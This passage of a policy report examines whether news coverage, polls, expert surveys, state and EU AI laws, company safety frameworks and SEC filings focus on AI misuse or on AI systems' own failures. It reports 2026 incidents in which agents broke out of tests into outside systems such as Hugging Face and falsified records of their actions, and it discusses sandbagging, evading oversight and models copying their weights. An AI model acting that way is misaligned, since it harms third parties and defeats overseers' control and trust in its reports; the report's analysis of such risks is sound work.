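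The misuse domain is also broad, covering government surveillance and plagiarism, so a pupil who submits a machine-written essay could count as a malicious actor. Meanwhile, the domain for system failures includes dangerous capabilities that a criminal might exploit.

The ratio of 1.7 to 1 is about the same as the ratio of malicious use to development faults in Li and colleagues' count of 499 generative-AI incidents. That count also relied mainly on news articles, so we would expect the ratios to be similar whether or not journalists covered each kind of harm in proportion to how often it happened.

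### American outlets on the left and right

Allaham and colleagues also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered misuse more often than any other risk, while left-leaning outlets covered it about as often as socioeconomic harm.

| Risk domain | Left | Left-centre | Right-centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
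| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 37.7% | 40.2% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | lower than left | lower than left | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | lower than left | lower than left | 36.1% |

The misuse in these articles was often political. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government might use AI to push a left-wing agenda or remove conservative opinions from the internet. Left-leaning outlets warned that extremists might use it to spread far-right content and baseless claims of voter fraud. Very few of the left-leaning articles mentioned the danger of AI systems advising terrorists on biological weapons, a kind of misuse that worries many safety researchers.

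The two sides also wrote about different kinds of failure. Left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily get around. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on human extinction and loss of control. These descriptions rest on the researchers' reading of examples, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets. Still, the differences suggest that readers' ideas of "misuse" and "failure" depend a good deal on where they get their news.

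### A wider sample and the effect of ChatGPT

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers the same period but a larger set of countries. It analyses 16,312 articles from 27 countries, using a different list of risks. Half of the articles (50.6%) mentioned what the paper calls societal risks, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as loss of privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, a category that includes human extinction, misalignment and loss of control.

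Societal risks include several different kinds of harm. Economic risks, including lost jobs, appeared in about 25% of all the articles, and deception and manipulation, a form of misuse, appeared in about 18%. Economic risks also appeared more often than deception and manipulation in the pooled six-country figures. Deception and manipulation appeared about two and a half times as often as existential risk.

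However, we can't learn from this study how often the news covered ordinary failures. The researchers had a category for system and operational failures, but it was one of six, out of 12, that they left out of the results because GPT-4o didn't sort articles into them reliably enough. A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude from the published ranking that journalists had ignored faulty systems.

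Earlier evidence shows how misuse became so prominent. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The sites' combined monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

The researchers took 200 sentences about danger from each period, and two people independently judged AI's role in each sentence. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences according to one judge and 31% according to the other. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraud, that readily available text generators had made easier.

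The other main cause was vague warnings. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% by one judge's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. After the launch, nearly half of the sentences that presented AI as a danger gave no specific reason, so they can't count as evidence that the debate emphasises either misuse or loss of control.

### What Americans worry about

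Opinion polls have a similar problem. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The results were gloomy:

- 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.
- 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.
- 71% thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% more secure.
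- 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

We can't tell from these answers whether people were thinking of misuse. Someone who expects their data to become less secure may fear a thief, a company that collects too much, or a chatbot that mistakenly reveals their messages to a stranger. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may be worried only about their job. A poll about "AI risk" in general can therefore record a lot of concern without measuring concern about either misuse or autonomous failure.

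Asking people to describe their fears in their own words is more informative. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) did this with 330 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The participants wrote down their fears before seeing anyone else's, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes.

| Fear | Mentions |
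|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 |
| More misinformation | 55 |
| Uncontrollable AI | 49 |
| Less inventive thinking | 42 |
| Opaque decisions by AI systems | 27 |
| Bias | 26 |
| Overreliance | 20 |
| AI becoming conscious | 19 |
| Loss of privacy | 17 |
| More global conflict | 17 |
| Weaker social ties | 11 |

Fears about jobs were the most common in this study, coming up more than twice as often as irresponsible use and almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI. Losing a job to a system that works as intended is a structural harm, which involves neither misuse nor failure.

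The gap between irresponsible use and uncontrollable AI is fairly small and depends on how concerns are grouped. "Irresponsible use" covers crime, unauthorised surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, but also AI's energy use and violations of intellectual property rights. Without these last two, the gap might shrink or disappear. But most people who mentioned misinformation were thinking of deepfakes, such as fake videos of public figures or imitations of a relative's voice. If we count all of those as misuse, it has up to 121 mentions, compared with 94 for uncontrollable AI, bias and conscious AI together. That lead is too small to conclude that the public sees AI mainly as a tool for criminals.

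Moreira and colleagues summarise their results differently, stressing that the public fears AI getting out of control. This emphasis makes more sense as a comparison with the other group they studied, the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI. In *Time*'s interviews with these people, the most common fears were about jobs, privacy, irresponsible use and global conflict. Uncontrollable AI was not among the leading themes. But *Time* tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so their answers depended partly on the questions.

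### The failures that people recognise

People may also find some dangers easier to think of than others. The Carnegie Mellon group that counted the 499 incidents tested this in August 2025 by surveying 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). The survey used 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, many of them based on real incidents. In one, a lawyer copies Waso's work into court filings without checking it.

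Each participant saw one scenario in one of two versions. The shorter version described only what somebody was using Waso for, and participants said what might go wrong. The longer version also described the failure, and participants rated how likely something similar was to happen in the real world.

In the shorter version, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use. The group's incident count shows almost the reverse pattern, with 40% of incidents involving malicious use and only 11% involving hallucination. The answers are evidence against the idea that the public thinks of AI risk mainly as misuse.

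There are good reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Most of the scenarios asked participants to imagine using Waso themselves, and few people would imagine themselves as criminals. The participants were also unusually familiar with the technology, since 93% used at least one generative AI tool. Li and colleagues suggest that such people notice the failures they experience directly, and a regular user will have seen many more invented facts than frauds.

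In the longer version, by contrast, participants generally rated failures in how people use AI as more likely than other failures. Everyone who read about pupils using Waso to write their essays rated this as very likely. But the researchers' category of failures in use also includes carelessness and unwelcome use, so a high rating for it does not necessarily mean a high rating for malice. Together, the two versions suggest that people readily believe in misuse when somebody describes it, even though it isn't the first thing they think of when they consider using a chatbot.

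### What experts put first

One might expect specialists to pay more attention to misalignment than journalists or the public do. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from the MIT repository for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds, three in this case, and can see one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds.

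When the researchers asked which three risks worried them most over the next five years, the answers were widely spread. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. These were the leaders:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Misuse |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% | Mostly structural |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Misuse |
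| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% | Mostly structural |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Could be misuse, misalignment or accident |

Misuse takes first and third place here. But almost three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three, and only about five percentage points separate first place from fifth.

Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. The fifth risk, "dangerous capabilities", refers to what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or break into computers, regardless of who or what causes the harm. An expert who chose it may have been thinking of a terrorist, a misaligned agent or both.

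The experts also rated the severity of the risks they had expertise in. Misuse had no lead on this measure. On a scale from 1 to 5, weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, the same as dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The definition of false information covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, so an unintended harm was among the five risks rated most severe.

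The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if governments and companies carry on as they are. For misalignment, they thought practical, cost-effective precautions would cut the chance by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. The four-point difference means little, because the statistical uncertainty in the weapons figure alone runs from 15% to 27.5%.

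These numbers describe what the experts believed, and the researchers caution against treating them as real-world frequencies. The numbers are still useful for comparing the experts' concerns. The experts saw several dangers of similar size, rather than misuse as the main one with misalignment far behind. Some of the largest dangers came from competition and concentrated power.

### Whether the picture changed in July 2026

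Both large news studies end in October 2024, 21 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The claim that news coverage emphasises misuse over system failures is therefore well supported only up to October 2024.

Reuters, the New York Times, ABC News and Fortune all reported on the summer's incidents, in which agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Misuse was therefore no longer the only AI harm in the headlines, if it ever had been. These reports don't show that failures now get more coverage than misuse, because coverage of fraud and deepfakes may also have grown.

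In the six-country sample, the outlets published about 121 articles a month that mentioned misuse and 70 that mentioned system failures. If coverage of misuse had stayed the same, coverage of failures would have had to rise by 73% to match it. A major story could easily cause such a rise for a few weeks. Journalists would have to keep writing about failures after the first shock had passed to change the balance over a whole year.

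A new count would also have to decide how to classify the incidents. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after the break-in became public, and until then a reader could reasonably have assumed that a criminal had sent the agent. A language model sorting those early articles might well have classified them as cyberattacks, and so as misuse, although the break-in later became the best-known example of harm that nobody wanted.

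Public opinion may have moved too, but Pew carried out its survey five months before the attack. Repeating the same questions now would show whether people had become more worried about AI, but not what they were worried about. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask each respondent separately how much they fear criminals using AI, AI systems doing harm that nobody intended, and losing their job.

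## Do laws, company rules and safety tests deal mainly with misuse?

Laws, company rules and safety tests mostly do not focus on misuse. The laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and the European Union all name loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written rules about their models' own conduct. The bigger gap is that nearly all of these texts are about catastrophes, so they miss most of the ordinary errors and minor acts of misalignment that account for nearly all the unintended harm on record.

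### The laws of California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same main definitions. Both acts require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

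According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
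- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is mainly misuse, and evading control is mainly misalignment. The item on unsupervised conduct covers both misuse and misalignment, because it depends on whether anyone supervised the model, not on whether anyone wanted the harm. It covers a gang that starts a hacking agent and leaves it unsupervised, as well as a company whose agent attacks a hospital's network without being told to. It apparently doesn't cover a gang that directs the model's attack step by step, so for cyberattacks the definition fits agents that attack without instructions better than it fits most hackers.

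California's legislators refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" in their reasons for the act. The matching passage in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions catastrophic risks without naming a cause.

Both acts largely leave out ordinary error. Suppose a hospital's AI system miscalculates a drug dose and 120 patients die over a month. The acts might not cover this, because the deaths may not count as a single incident, doctors were supposed to be supervising, and a miscalculation is not murder or assault. The New York State Senate's original bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came slightly closer to covering such a case. Its threshold was higher, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it included conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of "intent, recklessness,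 or gross negligence" if a person did it. It might therefore have covered a grossly careless system that nobody supervised.

### Which incidents developers must report

Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which are of four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
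3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

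Few of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 would meet these conditions. As far as we know, the false murder tip, the breach of the Australian health portal and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage from the Hugging Face attack was far below $1 billion. Only the item on deception could plausibly apply to that attack, because some agents falsified the record of their actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an imagined grader, not to escape the company's monitoring.

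A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model would not have to report under the RAISE Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act does not treat such companies as frontier developers.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. The legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

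New York's original bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This nearly defines autonomous failure, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the bill's list of incidents with California's.

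Her objection has some merit. A developer could not report every time an agent did something its user had not asked for, such as adding a comment to a program. But the condition about increased risk would have excluded nearly all such minor cases. The amended act leaves out many serious near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster.

One provision in both acts does fit the events of 2026, most of which began in developers' own tests. It requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. Both states exempt the summaries from their open-records laws, so the public will not see them.

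The states may revise some of these rules. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of an incident. From 2028, New York's new oversight office can propose any change to the act. Both laws may also face a federal challenge. According to DWT, President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

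### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects, whatever the cause. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, refers to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

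The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in the details. It is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), who can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
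- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful people;
- loss of control, which the Code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Three of the four items on the list are mainly about misuse, although the one on weapons also covers accidents. A reader who saw only this list could reasonably conclude that European regulators put misuse first.

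The Code also lists ten model tendencies that might create a systemic risk, none of which requires a malicious user. They include misalignment, false output, bias, unreliability, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's rights. A developer's assessment therefore covers ordinary error, but only if it could cause harm on a very large scale.

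The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than the American ones. It covers any "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. One victim is enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

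Signatories also agree to keep records before anything goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company recognises a serious incident. OpenAI's staff lost one of their agents' message boards this way.

### Company safety frameworks

Before any law required it, the three leading developers each wrote a safety framework: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one.

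| Developer | Thresholds for help to attackers | Provisions on the model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Model autonomy (December 2023, removed as a threshold in April 2025); safeguards against a misaligned model (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Autonomous abilities (September 2023); a written case that misaligned goals are under control (October 2024); sabotage by AI systems (February 2026) |
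| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Autonomy (May 2024); reasoning that could undermine human control (February 2025) |

All three companies therefore considered the model's own conduct in the first versions of their rules. They first focused mainly on whether a model could act alone, for example by acquiring money and running copies of itself. Most provisions on deception and misaligned goals came later, between October 2024 and April 2025.

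In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating autonomy as a category with its own threshold and moved it to a list of subjects for further research. That list also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. But in the same update, OpenAI called for safeguards against a misaligned model as well as malicious users.

All three frameworks also set thresholds for models that can speed up AI research. The risk from these models is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment, because a thief could use such a model to build dangerous systems, but the model could also help create successors that its developer cannot control.

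The frameworks leave out smaller harms. OpenAI's 2025 version covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A deleted database and the break-in at Hugging Face both fall far below that threshold. Such harms do not trigger the strictest precautions, but this does not show that the companies ignore them, since they have other rules for everyday product safety.

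### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

Whether a safety test deals with misuse depends partly on how people use its results. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A test of hacking skill such as ExploitGym measures a capability, so its result shows how much damage the model could do, whether a criminal directs it or it acts alone.

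But because such a test tells the model to attack, it gives little information about whether the model would attack without being told to. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The first leaves its test environment in one run out of 1,000, and the second in one out of ten. They get the same score, though the second is far more dangerous to an honest user. To find the difference, a developer has to examine the models' behaviour, including what they did outside the task.

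AISI did this kind of examination when it searched for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Other tests cover only attacks. For example, every case in the InjecAgent benchmark includes hostile instructions. The state laws emphasise tests of ability, because they call for developers to set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A careless model with modest abilities may never reach such a threshold, even if millions of people use it.

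Testing conduct is also harder because a model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. The Code requires evaluators to show that their results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and its definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead mistook a real network for a simulation.

### What each kind of measure can stop

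Refusals and checks on users do not prevent harm when the user is honest, as the case of the programmer's deleted database shows. They also would not help if a hospital clerk asked an agent to merge duplicate patient records and it merged the records of two different women with the same name.

| Measure | What it acts on | Effect on misuse | Effect when the user is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The request | Block requests that show a harmful aim | None |
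| Checks on users | The person | Keep out or remove people likely to do harm | None |
| Limits on permissions | The system | Limit what a hijacked agent can reach | Limit the damage from errors and misaligned acts |
| Reliability tests | The system | Little | Find faults before release |
| Incident reports | The system, after the event | Reveal new kinds of abuse | Reveal faults that other systems may share |
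| Security | The model and its surroundings | Keeps intruders out | Helps to keep the model in |

Limits on permissions are useful because they work whatever the cause of the failure. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the conditions that can lead to an incident, such as extensive privileges on a user's computer that the agent's task does not need. If the clerk's agent can only suggest a merger, a person has a chance to notice the mistake. Such limits make agents less convenient, since people use them largely to avoid approving every step.

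Incident reports help only if they contain enough information to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and to make them available to investigators. Public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, which investigators may need to tell an error from misalignment.

Security measures can protect against both misuse and harmful actions by the AI itself. The European Code's definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by people such as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company's computers. The same locked-down network can stop a spy from stealing a model and stop the model from leaving. But the company has to watch for both, because it may not notice an agent getting out if it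 monitors only for intruders.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures to study which AI risks companies acknowledge. If companies talked only about misuse, we would expect them to name scams more readily than faults in their own products.

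The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. In these cases, the researchers checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

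Half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a risk type that the company mentioned at neither time. The results varied greatly by type:

- For system failures, companies had disclosed the risk type in 67% of incidents.
- For fraud, scams and manipulation, they had done so in 58%, leaving 42% undisclosed.
- For what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power, they had done so in only 2%.

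Companies disclosed the risk of failure somewhat more often than the risk of fraud. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because companies are more likely to pay for failures. When a car's driver-assistance system fails, its maker may face a recall and a lawsuit. When a scammer puts a deepfake advertisement on Facebook, the victims bear most of the loss, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

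The wording of the filings supports this explanation. The researchers examined 383 disclosed incidents in the MIT repository's domain for AI safety, failures and limitations. For 245 of them (64%), the relevant passages described harm only to the company, such as fines or lost revenue. So companies do write about AI failures that threaten their profits, but they often leave out the people those failures hurt.

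This is some evidence against the claim that companies talk only of misuse, but it does not show that they put failures first. The nine-point gap between failures and fraud is modest, and the researchers' "system failures" category includes systems that somebody attacked. The matching was also lenient. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, so a vague warning could count as a match.

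The sample also leaves out much of the misuse on record. Malicious actors and misuse made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901, largely because reports of deepfakes and scams often don't name the company whose system was involved. The study excludes private companies too, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

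Companies now disclose the risk of system failures more often. From 2016 to 2019, companies did not disclose the type of risk involved in 61% of system failures, and every disclosed case involved Tesla. From 2024 to 2026, that share was 19%, and Alphabet had the most disclosed cases. But companies rarely mention specific incidents. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents themselves, and in most cases where they had already disclosed the risk, they left the passage unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

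### Official responses to the 2026 incidents

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026 over break-ins by their agents, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

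The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Their argument is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased research model in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

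The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers were real. However, the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and OpenAI never planned to test its agents on another company's servers. The Commission could also cite Recital 110, which states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists a commitment to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an exemption in the Act. The exemption would be harder to claim for any model that was already on sale when it broke into an outside system.

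The dispute matters more for autonomous failure than for misuse. The public can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so it makes some sense for the law to apply from release. But an agent can do harm before release, during training or testing. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover the stage when most of the known break-ins happened.

International statements that autumn also covered how AI systems behave. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", though The Next Web noted that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Both promises could help against misuse as well as autonomous failure.

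The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more specific about control in a statement from his office on 30 November. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

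Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. An agreement about military decisions would not have applied to the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked civilian computers during commercial tests.

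## Why would public debate lean towards misuse?

English-language news up to October 2024 covered misuse more than AI systems' own failures, and there are at least seven possible explanations. The best supported is that fraud and deepfakes already have visible victims. Psychologists have also shown that people judge the same harm as worse when somebody intended it, but their experiments were about pay cuts and water shortages, not AI. The evidence for the other explanations is mixed or indirect, and some are conjecture.

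Most of the relevant studies measured what the public thinks, not what journalists choose to cover. We can use them to explain news coverage only if we assume that journalists react as their readers do, or write about what they expect readers to care about.

### Misuse has visible victims

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Anyone who has read about a father losing his savings to a cloned voice can picture another fraud like it. An AI agent wrecking its own user's work is harder to picture, because few people had used agents before 2025. If visibility explains the emphasis on misuse, a well-publicised failure should attract as much attention as a well-publicised fraud.

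In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The scores run from −100% to +100%, with zero as neutral. Of the 71 statements, "AI is misused by criminals" scored highest for personal risk (68.4%) and second highest for likelihood (67.7%), just behind self-driving cars. AI escaping human control scored 57.2% for risk but only 18.1% for likelihood.

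Participants rated criminal misuse 11 points riskier than runaway AI but almost 50 points more likely, as we would expect if they had seen examples only of criminal misuse. But across all 71 statements, likelihood and risk had no significant relationship, so we can't conclude that criminal misuse seemed riskier because it seemed more likely.

Americans gave similar answers in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). Of eight possible effects of AI, they worried most about realistic fake photos and recordings that could manipulate an election. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about this, and another 18% were "very concerned". AI-generated calls and messages that trick people into giving up personal information came second. Fewer than a third were very or extremely concerned about robots providing healthcare. Because the researchers supplied the list, these answers don't show which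 effects people would have named unprompted.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, deserves less weight. Every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse gave it the highest possible risk score, which suggests that very few people rated each statement. The German participants gave their highest risk score to the idea that AI would increase social justice.

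Cases without a malicious user provide the best evidence that visibility matters more than malice. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined internet searches to advise campaigners on how to talk about AI risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots, including the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite open letters from prominent scientists and an international summit at Bletchley Park.

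The timing doesn't prove that the suicides caused the rise, and a child's death would attract attention whatever its cause. But it suggests that people can become interested in AI harm that has a victim but no criminal. Similarly, when regular chatbot users imagined a chatbot going wrong, they thought first of bad answers, which they encounter far more often than fraud. So visibility leads people to focus on misuse only if they see more misuse than failure, as newspaper readers probably did before 2025.

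Visibility may also influence experts. Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all their experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth when people with relevant expertise rated its severity. They suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily. However, weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, so this effect can't be the main reason experts put misuse first.

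### Intended harm seems worse

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to imitate the voice of a woman's son and persuades her to send $5,000. Her neighbour loses the same amount because an AI payment agent sends it to the wrong account. Most people would blame the fraudster more than the agent's maker. They might also think the fraud did more damage, although the losses were equal.

The Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found this effect in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that he had made it on purpose so that employees would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, people who thought he had meant it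 rated the harm 39% higher.

In another experiment, 55 people read about a town with a severe water shortage. They then saw a rapid series of costs, such as $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total.

| What participants read | Average estimate | Difference from the true total of $2,862 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody caused the shortage on purpose | $2,753 | 4% too low |
| A man deliberately diverted the river | $5,120 | 79% too high |

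The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the gap persisted when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy, and when they asked for a separate figure for punishment, so careless arithmetic doesn't explain it.

Accounts of the comparison group differ. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, and the blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) describe a drought. If the cause was a drought, the experiment compared deliberate harm with a natural event rather than with carelessness. The pay experiment is therefore a better guide to AI, because a company is usually behind an AI failure.

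In Ames and Fiske's analysis, people's desire to condemn and punish the person responsible accounted for the entire difference between their estimates of intended and unintended harm. This makes the prediction for AI less certain, because people who are furious with a reckless developer may also exaggerate damage the developer never intended.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and other people rated harms of similar severity. All three groups rated intended harms as worse than accidental ones. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harms as less bad than the others did but rated intended harms about the same.

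Intent may even change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people read about a nurse who cut off food to a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that the nurse did it on purpose credited the patient with more mental abilities than those who read that it was an accident.

These experiments support the mechanism, but none involved AI. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving people two news stories about the same loss, caused by a fraudster in one and a faulty AI agent in the other, and asking how serious each incident was and how much coverage it deserved.

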